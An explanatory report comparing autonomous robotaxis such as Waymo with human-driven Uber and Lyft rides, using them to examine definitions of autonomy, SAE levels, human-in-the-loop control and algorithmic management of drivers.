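# Autonomous and human-in-the-loop systems, compared through ride-hailing

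## A ride with a driver and a ride without one

An autonomous system is designed to carry out its whole task, within stated conditions, without needing a person to decide or act. A human-in-the-loop system cannot complete its task unless a person decides or acts at some step. These are working definitions, as writers define "the loop" in several competing ways.

Ride-hailing is convenient for comparing the two designs because companies now sell nearly the same service in both forms. A person drives a rideshare, which the passenger books through an app such as Uber or Lyft, while software drives a robotaxi. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, is the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, and its cars carry paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat.

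According to InsideEVs' *Waymo And Uber's Robotaxi Partnership Is Ending*, Uber customers in Austin and Atlanta can turn on autonomous rides in the app's settings, but Uber's software sends a human driver if no Waymo is nearby. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called this system "a little bit of a crapshoot". Waymo plans to move its service in both cities to its own app in January 2028.

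### How large the two services are

Waymo has grown quickly. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which cites TechCrunch. On February 17, 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles and more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 rides per vehicle per day. By early December, Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026) put the total at more than 500,000 paid rides a week in 15 markets.

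The number of cities depends on the date and on what counts as one city. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 on September 2, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. CNN counted 13 operating areas in November, a figure that WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) repeats. The usual figure for late 2026 is 15, which is only approximate.

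The human-driven side is far bigger, but it is hard to say by how much because Uber's trip count includes deliveries, such as meals. Uber (2026) reported 4.06 billion trips for the three months to September 30, 2026, or roughly 310 million a week. Aktiencheck.de's *Uber Quartalszahlen* (2026), an article on a German investment site, gives a recent weekly total of about 320 million rides and orders combined. It puts the value of customers' bookings at $29.5 billion for passenger rides and $28.5 billion for delivery.

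Lyft is a cleaner comparison because it doesn't deliver food. Kollmann (2026) reports in *Lyft Stock Hits the Brakes After Q3 Earnings* that Lyft provided 273.5 million rides in the same quarter, about 21 million a week, although that figure seems to include bicycles and scooters. By that count, Lyft alone provides around forty rides for every Waymo ride. The gap must be narrower in the neighborhoods where Waymo operates, since Lyft's rides come from many more places.

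The two businesses also overlap. Uber expects to have about 700 fully driverless vehicles on its app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027. It gets them through deals with other companies, according to InsideEVs.

### The same trip, step by step

Suppose the trip is a ride across Austin on ordinary city streets. In *Shifting, Not Shrinking* (2023), Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, three engineers at George Washington University, list the functions that make up a ride like this and who, or what, performs each. They took 11 rides in a public robotaxi service in the summer of 2022, interviewed 13 experts on robotaxi technology and operations, and drew on two long ethnographic studies of taxi and rideshare drivers. Their list leaves out pricing, routing and legal responsibility, so the entries below for those three steps describe common practice.

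| Step | Rideshare | Robotaxi with no safety driver aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Booking | App | App |
| Pricing | Software | Software |
| Matching car to rider | Software makes the offer; a driver accepts it | Software, with human dispatchers at some companies |
| Routing | Software suggests; the driver chooses | Software |
| Driving | Driver | Automated driving system |
| Puzzling situations on the road | Driver | Automated driving system, with advice from a remote assistant if needed |
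| Breakdowns and crashes, at the scene | Driver | Field support staff |
| Looking after the passenger | Driver and app | Remote support staff and app |
| Taking payment | App | App |
| Cleaning, and charging or refueling | Driver | Service technicians |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic |
| Answering for a crash | Usually the driver first, then insurers and sometimes the app company | The companies behind the car, in shares that vary and are often unsettled |

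Before the car arrives, the two trips are almost identical. The passenger types in a destination, and software quotes a price and picks a car. Matching is harder for the rideshare company, because its software has to find an offer that a driver will accept, a passenger will pay for, and the company can profit from. A robotaxi has no driver to turn down a job, so a simple rule such as "send the nearest car" can work. Even so, Kaplan and colleagues found human dispatchers at some robotaxi companies. A former dispatcher described spreading the cars around the service area so that customers waited no more than ten to fifteen minutes.

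Once the car arrives, the main difference is that an automated driving system (the hardware and software that together drive the car) does the work a person does in a rideshare. If the software has trouble interpreting a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant. The system keeps driving and may use or discard the assistant's advice.

Most of the other differences follow from the driver's absence. A rideshare driver also cleans the car, handles luggage, reminds passengers to wear seat belts and deals with flat tires. Without a driver, someone else has to do these jobs, or they don't get done. One of the experts in the study recalled a passenger who was so excited by her first minutes in a driverless car that she forgot her seat belt. A remote employee asked her through the car's speakers to buckle up before the ride resumed. For teenagers traveling alone, Waymo's support staff can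 hold a three-way call with a parent and send a second car to finish the trip, according to Infobae.

Remote staff can't do some of the things a driver does, such as lifting a suitcase or helping a blind passenger find the right door. An expert on accessible vehicles told Kaplan and colleagues that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part". But the same study cites an analysis of a robotaxi pilot in which some women preferred the driverless car because taxi or rideshare drivers had assaulted them.

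The crash row is the least settled. The division of work at the scene is fairly clear. Field support staff, many of them former safety drivers, go to the car, while at Waymo a team based in the United States coordinates with emergency services. It is less clear who is at fault and who pays. After a rideshare crash, the obvious first question is what the driver did. With no driver, responsibility may fall on the company that built the driving system, the one that owns the fleet or the one whose app took the booking, and these can be three different companies. Kaplan and colleagues expected the answer to depend on which business models prevail, and left the question to later work.

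### What counts as driving, and where

Engineering standards define driving fairly narrowly, as steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road from moment to moment, which they call the dynamic driving task. Choosing the destination and deciding when to leave fall outside it. A robotaxi passenger therefore still decides where the car goes, as a taxi passenger does, but takes no part in the driving.

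No company offers a car that can do this task everywhere. Each driving system is designed for certain roads, weather, speeds and hours, which the standards call its operational design domain. The most visible limit is the boundary of the service area. UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* reports that Waymo covered about 60 square miles in Nashville when it opened there in April 2026, and about 50 in San Diego when it opened there in September. The October expansion added nearly 250 square miles across five metropolitan areas. A passenger who wants to ride even one street past the edge of Waymo's map needs a rideshare driver, who has no comparable boundary.

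An operating domain can also shrink, as Waymo's did in November 2026. Until then its passengers could take freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 5 three driverless Waymos drove into a freeway construction zone in the Bay Area. The next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways on November 11. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones and similar incidents on May 18. Waymo suspended paid freeway rides in all five areas the same day. It said the construction zone encounters had caused no injuries or collisions. Rides on city streets continued,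 and so did freeway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

Losing access to freeways was expensive. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, said in remarks reprinted by WFTV that robotaxi companies need freeways to reach airports, and that airport trips are a large part of the money to be made.

The episode also shows a difficulty with the idea of an operating domain. Some of its boundaries are fixed, and software can check them against a map. Others appear overnight, when a road crew sets out cones, or within seconds, when a police officer holds back traffic. The car has to recognize those boundaries itself, and if it fails, the limits its makers wrote down don't help much.

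When a driverless car reaches a limit and cannot continue, it should come to a safe stop, for example by parking at the roadside. The standards call this stopped state the minimal risk condition. A rideshare driver with a smoking engine would also pull over, but a driverless car must be able to do so by itself because nobody aboard can take over. This ability also separates two of the levels in the best-known classification of driving systems.

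### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. In plain words they are as follows.

| Level | Who does the driving task | What happens when the system reaches its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person; the car may warn or brake briefly | The person is already driving |
| 1 | A person, while the system either steers or controls speed | The person is already driving |
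| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; a person watches the road the whole time | The person takes over at once |
| 3 | The system, within its operating domain | The system asks a person to take over, with some notice |
| 4 | The system, within its operating domain | The system brings the car to a safe stop by itself |
| 5 | The system, anywhere a person could reasonably drive | The system brings the car to a safe stop by itself |

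At level 2 a person must watch the road at all times, even with their hands off the wheel. At level 3 that person may look away but must be ready to drive again when the system alerts them. Level 4 needs no such person, so the car can travel empty or with a passenger asleep in the back. The level describes what the makers designed the system to do, so putting a safety driver aboard for testing doesn't by itself lower a level 4 system's rating.

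Today's driverless taxis are level 4. Unlike cars at lower levels, they do the whole driving task and can stop safely without help from anyone aboard. They are not level 5 because they drive only inside a mapped area and on permitted kinds of road. A level 5 taxi company would have no service map, and if a regulator or road crew closed one class of ordinary road, its cars would still be on roads they were designed for.

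Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars and an early critic of the SAE levels, thought level 5 was close to irrelevant. In *Of the SAE's robocar "levels" only level 4 will be meaningful*, Templeton (2016) recalled a safari guide who drove off the road to follow a leopard, over young trees and through streambeds. A car that could go anywhere would have to do that too, he argued, and he saw no customers who would pay for the ability. The safari is an unfair test because the SAE levels concern driving on roads, but his economic point still holds. Many small tracks serve one or two households, and a company gains little by teaching its cars to use them. Ten years later, the leading service is still expanding area by area.

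Templeton's larger objection is that the levels are not steps on one path. SAE has said that it intends no such progression, but people still read each numbered level as a better version of the one below. Templeton argued that level 2 systems grew out of driver-assistance technology, which engineers built assuming that a person would catch its mistakes. A car with nobody in it must be orders of magnitude more reliable, and many level 2 designs have no obvious way to get there. He also reported that Google experimented in 2013 with cars that hand control back to an inattentive driver, judged the handover unsafe, and removed the steering wheel from its experimental vehicles. Google's project, which became Waymo, skipped level 3. Templeton did accept one connection, between levels 3 and 4, because a level 3 car must be able to stop safely if its driver fails to respond.

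He would drop the levels and classify cars by the roads and conditions they can handle. The freeway suspension is good evidence for his view. Waymo's cars were level 4 both before and after November 11, so a passenger in Phoenix could not have learned from the level that the trip to the airport had just become slower. But the passenger can learn from the level whether anyone in the car has to watch the road, which a list of permitted roads would not show.

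The claim that level 2 leads nowhere is more open to doubt. Templeton uses Tesla as an example of a company selling supervised driving, but Infobae now lists it among Waymo's expanding competitors in robotaxis. If Tesla can run a large driverless service on technology it developed for supervised driving, there is at least one path from level 2 to driverless cars.

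## What it means for a person to be in the loop

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A control loop is a cycle in which a system senses its surroundings, decides what to do, acts, and senses again to find out what changed. A rideshare driver repeats this cycle continuously. She sees the car ahead slow down, decides to brake, presses the pedal, and looks again to judge whether she pressed hard enough. In a robotaxi, sensors and software go through the same cycle.

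Engineers made their main effort to model the whole loop, including the human operator, between about 1955 and 1970, according to *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020).

A person can be in the loop while a machine does the acting. In the late 1970s, engineers at MIT who worked on undersea robot arms wrote a sample program for taking a nut off a bolt. The arm grips the nut, turns it and pulls. If the pull meets more than a set amount of resistance, the nut is still on the bolt, so the arm lets go and repeats the turn. Otherwise the job is done and control returns to the operator. A computer runs that loop by itself, but a person wrote the steps, chose the force and started the program, and can stop it at any moment by pulling on a control stick. In this arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the computer's fast loop runs inside a slower one, in which the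 person watches and sometimes steps in.

A robotaxi with a safety driver aboard has the same structure. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described jobs like the safety driver's as combining "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do", and people tend to do them badly.

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers distinguish three roles a person can have. A person is in the loop if the system can't finish its task without them, on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene, and out of the loop if it acts without them watching or being able to intervene. Authors who use these terms set the boundaries between them differently.

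Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, distinguish between a person being in, on and out of the loop by who approves an action and how much time there is. With a person in the loop, software recommends each action and acts only after the person approves. This suits decisions that come slowly, such as planning a spacecraft's trajectory. With a person on the loop, the software acts independently, sends status updates and receives guidance, which makes sense when events move too fast for approval. With the person out of the loop, the software may get some instructions at the start and then works alone, perhaps because nobody can communicate with it regularly.

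In *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, Firlej and Taeihagh (2020) compared American policy on weapons and on vehicles. They define being in the loop as having constant physical control, as an ordinary driver does, and being on the loop as being able to override the machine, usually as a last resort. They place the safety driver on the loop, although elsewhere in the article they describe safety drivers as "in the loop" during road tests.

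These two definitions apply to different parts of a rideshare. When the driver taps "accept" on a trip, she approves a software recommendation, which fits Hobbs and Li's definition, but she isn't physically controlling anything. When she steers, she fits Firlej and Taeihagh's definition, but she has no recommendation to approve. The broader working definition of a human-in-the-loop system covers both actions.

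Being on the loop also depends on time. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon that picks its own target but gives a human operator a very short period to veto the attack. Whether she can really use that veto depends on how long she has, what she can see and the rules for when to step in. The same goes for a safety driver. If the car makes a bad turn, an attentive driver may catch it with two seconds to spare, but a quarter of a second is too short to react.

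A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel falls into another of Firlej and Taeihagh's categories, control by design. People exercise this control beforehand by testing and certifying the system and fitting it with data recorders and crash alerts. The category is useful for deciding who should answer for a failure, but it stretches the idea of human control, since people also design and test elevators and dishwashers.

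### Ten levels and four stages

Three positions make a coarse scale, and researchers have tried finer ones. The best known is the ten-level scale in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a technical report on remotely operated undersea machines. Later writers usually reprint the levels in roughly the following form. The ride-hailing examples are not part of the original.

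| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts alone | A driver who finds her own way |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | An app that lists every open ride request nearby |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A map app that shows three routes |
| 4 | Recommends one option | A map app that shows one route |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | An app that assigns a trip once the driver taps "accept" |
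| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | A car that announces a lane change and makes it unless the driver cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A car that brakes in an emergency and then shows a warning |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Fleet software that sends the nearest car and keeps a log for staff |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer decides to | A robotaxi that contacts remote staff only when its software flags a problem |
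| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | An airbag |

The most important difference on this scale is between level 5, where nothing happens unless the person acts, and level 6, where the computer goes ahead unless the person stops it. A designer can move a system from one level to the other by changing one default setting, and the two versions might look almost the same on the screen.

The scale describes a whole service less well. A rideshare sits at level 1 for steering, level 4 for routing and level 5 for matching, and an average of those numbers would be meaningless. The scale also assumes separate decisions that a computer can propose and a person can accept or refuse. A safety driver deals with a continuous stream of small steering and braking actions, which none of the ten levels describes very well.

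Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single number for the whole system would hide the difference between two kinds of weapon that Firlej and Taeihagh describe. A Samsung sentry gun finds targets automatically with motion detectors but can't move or fire by itself, while guided munitions steer and detonate automatically but don't choose their targets.

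The four stages also show where people fit into each ride. When a rideshare driver follows a map app, software gathers and analyzes the traffic data, while the driver chooses the route and drives it. A robotaxi's remote assistant takes part only when the car requests help, for example with a confusing street. The car's sensors gather the information and the assistant helps to analyze it, but the driving system still decides and acts.

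Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the model to guide design as well as description. Because automation changes what people do and can give them new coordination work, they argued that designers should first choose levels of automation by their effect on human performance, then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The case for using the model this way is weaker. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with Kaber that models of this kind may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match real life. The stages are useful for recording who does what, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a safety driver will do it.

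### Who is helping whom

All of these schemes describe where the person is in relation to a machine's loop. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, think that in many systems the machine is in the person's loop instead. They compare software that recommends videos with software that warns a doctor that the steroids she is prescribing may be wrong for a patient with diabetes. The video software takes corrections from people but makes the final choice itself. The doctor can change the prescription, or reply that the patient is in acute pain and that relieving it matters more.

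They use "human-in-the-loop" only for the video case, in which the AI is in charge and people guide or correct it. They call the doctor's case "AI-in-the-loop" because she is in charge and the software assists her. She would keep treating patients if the software disappeared.

Under these definitions, the label for rideshare driving changes to AI-in-the-loop, because a person drives with help from software. The robotaxi is now human-in-the-loop, because its software does the driving and occasionally sends a person a request for help. The three schemes classify the same cars as follows.

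| Who is involved in the driving | Firlej and Taeihagh | Hobbs and Li | Natarajan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rideshare driver | In the loop | No clear place, as no software recommends each action | AI-in-the-loop |
| Robotaxi with a safety driver | On the loop | On the loop | Human-in-the-loop |
| Robotaxi with remote assistance only | Control by design, unless the remote person can take over | On the loop while the assistant is giving guidance | Human-in-the-loop |

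These papers seem to disagree about cars mostly because they use "human-in-the-loop" to mean different things. This report follows the older usage, in which a rideshare is human-in-the-loop, and uses "AI-in-the-loop" as a more specific description of what the software does for the driver.

The distinction is useful mainly for evaluation. Natarajan and colleagues argue that accuracy is a reasonable way to judge software that is in charge, but that evaluating software that assists a person requires testing the two together. A map app might predict travel times very accurately and still make drivers worse off if reading it takes their eyes off the road.

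Natarajan and colleagues' own examples are less convincing. They put route planning under automation and driving in dense cities under collaboration, with a human at the wheel and AI helping to avoid collisions. Waymo's cars now drive through dense cities with nobody at the wheel, so the division can't follow from the task alone. Natarajan and colleagues do allow for some movement between the two types, which they describe as nested. A well-defined piece of work looks fit for automation when considered by itself, but a person is in charge of the larger task around it. In ride-hailing, the wider view can instead put software in charge. The app assists each driver, but at the level of the whole company, software runs a marketplace and uses people to do the driving.

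### Control and automation together

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objected in 2020 that scales like the ten levels imply that more automation always means less human control. He proposed treating human control and automation as two separate dimensions, so that a design can score high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

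The camera is a good example, but it works because the photographer and the software do different things. If they both tried to set the focus at once, one would have to override the other. The same is true of steering, though a rideshare driver can have many automatic aids in her car and still make the turns she wants. Shneiderman is right about whole products, but it is much less clear that his claim holds for a single action at a single moment.

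Software and a person can share an action by performing it at different times. Hobbs and Li describe a system on American F-16 fighters that detects an imminent crash into the ground. The pilot flies normally, but if the plane gets so low that a pilot would already have pulled up, the software takes control, rolls the wings level and climbs. By their count, the system has saved 13 pilots since 2014. The usual labels don't fit it, because the software is on the loop and the person is in it. Automatic emergency braking works similarly in a rideshare car.

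This is awkward for a principle often paired with Shneiderman's view, that AI systems must leave people with ultimate authority (Xu, 2026, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*). For a few seconds, the F-16 pilot doesn't have that authority. Pilots can turn the system off, though, and one told researchers that a single mistake would probably lead them to do so. So the pilot has authority over the flight as a whole, and the software has it when a crash is imminent. This arrangement seems to be in the pilot's interest.

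### The charge of "humanwashing"

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, would rather people stopped talking about loops in most of these discussions. They use "humanwashing" by analogy with "greenwashing". A company can reassure customers and regulators by saying there is a human in the loop, without anyone having to explain what the human sees, when they can step in, or whether stepping in changes anything. Companies also have some legal incentive to use the phrase, since certain rights apply only to decisions a machine makes alone.

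"Loop" can mean two things here. A control loop runs from sensors to a decision, on to action, and back to the sensors. But someone who says "keep me in the loop" is asking for information and usually doesn't expect to do anything with it. A firm can say that a person is "in the loop" in this weaker sense while its customers assume that the person is part of the control loop. For example, if a bank's software rejects loan applications and an employee receives a list of them every Friday, she is in the loop only in the weaker sense.

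Wilson and colleagues add that decision systems of this kind usually have no loop. Information comes in from many sources and a decision goes out, but its effects don't flow back to those sources. They accept that the word fits machines with sensors and moving parts, and they reproduce one of Sheridan's diagrams as an example of a real loop. Driving is also a real loop, so a rideshare driver is literally in the loop and their criticism doesn't apply. It applies more to a claim such as "humans oversee our fleet", which could mean that someone can stop every car or that someone looks at a dashboard.

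They also dispute the assumption that adding a person improves decisions. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks, and where the AI was already better than the person. A pair can do worse than its better member and still beat the weaker one, so the result doesn't show that people add nothing. But it does mean that a company can't cite a person's presence as evidence of safety.

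Wilson and colleagues want detailed studies of what people in these jobs do, including how often they overrule the software. Such studies would be better than any definition, but someone reading a company's claim today needs a quicker check.

### Removing the person

One test is to imagine the person removed and ask what stops, how soon, and whether it stops safely. It is best to remove everyone in the role, because if only one remote assistant is away, another can answer the car's request for help. This test comes from none of the works above, although Natarajan and colleagues do something similar in reverse when they point out that the doctor could carry on without her software.

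| Person removed | What stops | How soon | Does it stop safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rideshare driver, on the road | The driving | Within seconds | No |
| Safety driver | Possibly nothing, until the system makes an error or reaches a limit | Anywhere from seconds to months | Only if the car can recover or make a safe stop by itself |
| Remote assistants | Cars that can't make sense of a scene alone | Minutes for the first car, with more to follow | It should, though a stopped car may block the street |
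| Depot cleaners | The service, one car at a time | Hours or days | Yes |

A rideshare driver is clearly in the loop while driving, because nobody else is steering and the car was not designed to drive itself. The service depends on her less before she accepts a trip, since if she becomes unavailable, the app offers the trip to another driver and the passenger waits a few more minutes.

For a safety driver, the result of the test depends on the car. Removing the driver from an early prototype might cause a crash on the first afternoon, while removing the driver from a mature level 4 car might make no difference for a very long time. Both drivers have the same job title and both cars would count as "human on the loop", even though the cars differ in how often the driver's attention is all that prevents a collision.

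When remote assistants are unavailable, the effects appear over minutes. A car that gets no answer should wait or park, so the main result is stuck cars and annoyed passengers, though a car stopped in front of a fire station can still create a safety problem. If the remote person can steer the car, losing the connection in the middle of a turn is much closer to losing a driver.

A robotaxi company depends on its depot cleaners, though hardly anyone would describe them as being in the loop. Without them, the company would run out of usable cars, and a passenger who vomits on the back seat can make a car unusable after a single trip. Without the technicians who charge or refuel the cars, the whole fleet might stop running within a day, although the cars would stop safely, most of them in the depot.

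The test measures how much a system depends on a person, which can differ from how much the person influences it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which described an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the system recommends. Without her, the system would stop at once and safely, so she is essential by the test, even though she exercises almost no judgment. To catch cases like hers, it helps to also ask what would change if a device that always says yes replaced the person. Replacing this operator would change very little, while replacing a good safety driver would change what happened each time she took the wheel, which a company can count.

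### Naming the task and the time scale

The removal test gives different answers for the same car because "autonomous" isn't a fixed property of a machine. Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, make this point formally. They argue that engineers should speak of a system operating autonomously at some task, since a self-driving car might have one degree of autonomy for driving and another for parking. They express the degree as

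autonomy = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here I is independence, the share of the initiative in a task that comes from the system rather than from people or other machines, on a scale from 0 to 1. C is the complexity of the task, which has no upper limit, and λ is a benchmark for what counts as complex at the time. A simple machine that needs no help, such as a washing machine, scores low because C is small, so it is automatic but not very autonomous. A system that needs constant help also scores low, because I is small. No system can score 1, since there is always a harder task.

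A fully independent system doing a task exactly as complex as the benchmark scores about 0.63. If the benchmark doubles because people have come to expect more of machines, the same system's score on the same task drops to about 0.39. This matches how people talk about machines. The first washing machines that ran by themselves must have seemed more remarkable than washing machines do now.

The formula is a limited guide to safety. Beernaert and colleagues assume that the system performs acceptably, and they note that a designer could score well by removing all outside help from a machine that needs it. A measure of initiative also doesn't distinguish harmless help from help that prevents a crash, unless someone divides the work into smaller tasks and gives the critical ones more weight.

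Whether a ride-hailing service has a person in the loop depends on where the system begins and ends, and a small change in that boundary can change the answer. If the system is one Waymo crossing Austin on a quiet afternoon, it is autonomous. If it is the whole fleet over a week, it is human-in-the-loop by the ordinary definition, because the service can't continue without people to clean, charge and repair the cars. A rideshare needs its driver on either scale, but during the second or so that the app takes to quote a fare, no person is involved in that ride either.

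## The human-driven ride: what the software decides and what the driver decides

For each rideshare trip, software estimates demand, sets a price, picks a driver, suggests a route and collects a rating. The driver decides when to work, whether to take the trip and how to drive. In *Working with Machines*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2015) called this use of software "algorithmic management", because the software assigns and evaluates work as a human manager would. They interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers in 13 American cities, only two of whom worked full time. They also compared the drivers' accounts with those of 12 passengers and read driver forums and company posts.

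### Estimating demand and setting the price

Cars take minutes to arrive, so Uber tries to have them nearby before riders request them. At airports, it invites waiting drivers to head for the terminal a few minutes before it expects a request. It has also sent drivers messages predicting busy nights.

For *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, Rosenblat and Stark (2016) collected such messages while following five online forums for Uber drivers over nine months, and interviewed seven drivers. They found that Uber described forecasts in much the same words as live measurements, so drivers could easily confuse the two. One driver complained that Uber had promised the biggest night of the year but "everything is dead". Uber's representative replied that predictions based on past years would never be completely accurate. No forecast is, but the driver bore the cost of this one because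 Uber paid only for trips.

The price rises in an area when requests outnumber the available cars. Uber calls this surge pricing, and drivers see the affected areas shaded on a map. The higher price is supposed to attract drivers and persuade some riders to wait. *Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* argues that surge pricing can help even if no extra driver comes, because the fixed number of cars then goes to the riders who value them most. This argument treats willingness to pay as a measure of value, but a rich passenger who dislikes walking may outbid a poor one who is late for work.

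The effect on drivers is less certain. More than half of the drivers Lee and colleagues interviewed weren't influenced by surge areas, which could appear and vanish within seconds. The surge rate also depended on where the passenger was. Rosenblat and Stark describe how a driver could enter an area where fares were 3.5 times the normal rate and receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. For *Getting Us There*, Karn and Hutson (2019) talked to about 150 Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers during paid rides in 23 American cities. Experienced drivers told them they had learned not to chase the surge and planned around rush hours and concerts instead.

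Surge seemed to work better where it covered a whole city, and some drivers there told Lee and colleagues that a notification got them to go out and drive. But Rosenblat and Stark cite an analysis by Diakopoulos suggesting that surge mostly moves drivers who are already working. A few dozen interviews aren't enough to determine which effect is larger.

The passenger's price no longer determines the driver's pay. Uber explains in its *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) that it locks in the price before the passenger requests the ride, while the driver's pay depends partly on how far away the driver is. Uber therefore keeps more of the passenger's payment when a nearby driver takes the trip. Consumer Reports had accused Uber of charging people different prices for the same ride. Uber replied that prices change within seconds as demand and traffic change, and that it doesn't personalize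 them.

### Matching cars to riders

Uber once gave each rider the closest available driver immediately. It now waits a few seconds to gather a batch of riders and drivers, then pairs them to reduce the average wait, according to Uber's *Matching riders with drivers*. Suppose there are two riders and two cars, with these pick-up times in minutes.

| | Rider 1 | Rider 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | 2 | 3 |
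| Car B | 3 | 9 |

If rider 1 asks first and gets the nearest car, car A arrives in 2 minutes. Rider 2 then gets car B and waits 9 minutes, so the total wait is 11 minutes. If the software considers both requests together, it can send car B to rider 1 and car A to rider 2. Each rider then waits 3 minutes, which is one minute more for rider 1 and six fewer for rider 2, and the total falls to 6 minutes.

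With two cars and two riders, the software can pair them in only two ways. With ten of each, there are more than 3.6 million ways, though standard algorithms can find the best one without checking them all. A robotaxi company has the same problem, and sending its nearest car first would waste the same five minutes, but it has no drivers who might decline a trip.

Now suppose driver B declines rider 1. If A is the only other car, one of the two riders must wait until a car becomes free. If the next closest car, C, is 6 minutes from rider 1 and 5 minutes from rider 2, the platform has to work out the assignment again. Keeping A with rider 2 and sending C to rider 1 gives a total of 9 minutes, while switching A to rider 1 and sending C to rider 2 gives 7. B's refusal therefore changes the best job for A, and if A has already set off toward rider 2, the platform must either cancel that match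 or accept the slower plan.

Drivers take about ten seconds on average to decide to decline a trip, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Matching Mechanism to Reduce Uber/Lyft Customer Wait, Improve Revenue*. In 2015, Lee and colleagues found that drivers had no button for declining a trip and had to let the 15-second offer run out.

Because refusals delay rides, a company can try to predict them. *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026) gives each possible pair of rider and driver a match value, which reflects things like pick-up distance, and a probability that the driver will accept, both between 0 and 1. Drivers who are farther away are more likely to refuse, which is another reason not to send B on the nine-minute pick-up.

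Lyft's normal system offers each ride to one driver at a time. A companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026), studies what happens if the company notifies several drivers about the same ride. If drivers A and B each have a 60% chance of accepting rider 1, and they decide independently, notifying both raises the chance that someone accepts to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. But each driver can receive only one notification per cycle, so neither can be notified about rider 2. If both drivers accept rider 1, Lyft has to turn one away.

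### Routes and ratings

After the driver accepts a ride, the app suggests a route. The driver can ignore it, but a passenger may complain. Larry, who drove near Austin, told Rosenblat and Stark that Uber cut his pay for one trip by about half after a passenger said he had taken an inefficient route. Uber returned the money after he sent in dashcam footage of the passenger directing him turn by turn. Sarah, a driver in Seattle, liked Uber's tracking because it discouraged drivers from taking passengers the long way around. Uber's tracking record can also protect an honest driver, but Larry needed his own footage to explain why he had left the suggested route.

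The passenger then rates the driver from one to five stars. In 2015, Uber drivers generally needed an average of around 4.6 over their last 500 rated trips. Drivers below that average risked deactivation, meaning suspension or permanent removal from the app. A driver who received four stars from every passenger would therefore be at risk.

Drivers told Lee and colleagues that passengers gave them lower ratings for traffic, surge prices and GPS errors. Many also believed that passengers rated them as harshly as they rated restaurants, but most of the passengers said they were more lenient with drivers. Some drivers stopped worrying once they were safely above the threshold, because one bad rating barely changes an average of hundreds of ratings.

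A single score also combines different qualities. Lyft asked passengers to consider whether the driver was friendly, safe and a good navigator. A passenger looking at their phone could miss that a friendly driver was following the car ahead too closely, and give five stars.

### What the design expects of the driver

The driver does all the physical work. The software depends on her to have a license and a suitable car, pay attention, handle situations nobody planned for, help with bags or a wheelchair, and accept the price on offer.

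When Lee and colleagues did their study, applicants had to be over 21, have a license and a car in good condition, and pass a background check. The license is the easiest of these requirements for the company to check. Training was a short video orientation.

The car is more complicated because its owner has to know what it costs to run. Most of the Uber and Lyft drivers Karn and Hutson talked to didn't know, or had trouble estimating, what each mile cost them in maintenance and lost resale value. The apps showed income but didn't track expenses. For a minimum-fare trip in Savannah in 2015, the passenger paid $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, leaving the driver at most $3.20 before fuel. A driver who counts only the $3.20 may keep accepting trips that lose money.

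Companies can't easily ensure that drivers are alert. At the time of Karn and Hutson's study, Uber required a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving and Lyft after 14, but neither app counted hours on the other, and some drivers switched between them to keep working. Bonuses for completing a set number of rides also kept drivers working longer than they had planned. Rosenblat and Stark found that drivers who tried to log off could get a message urging them to stay because demand was high, and that some kept driving despite being very tired.

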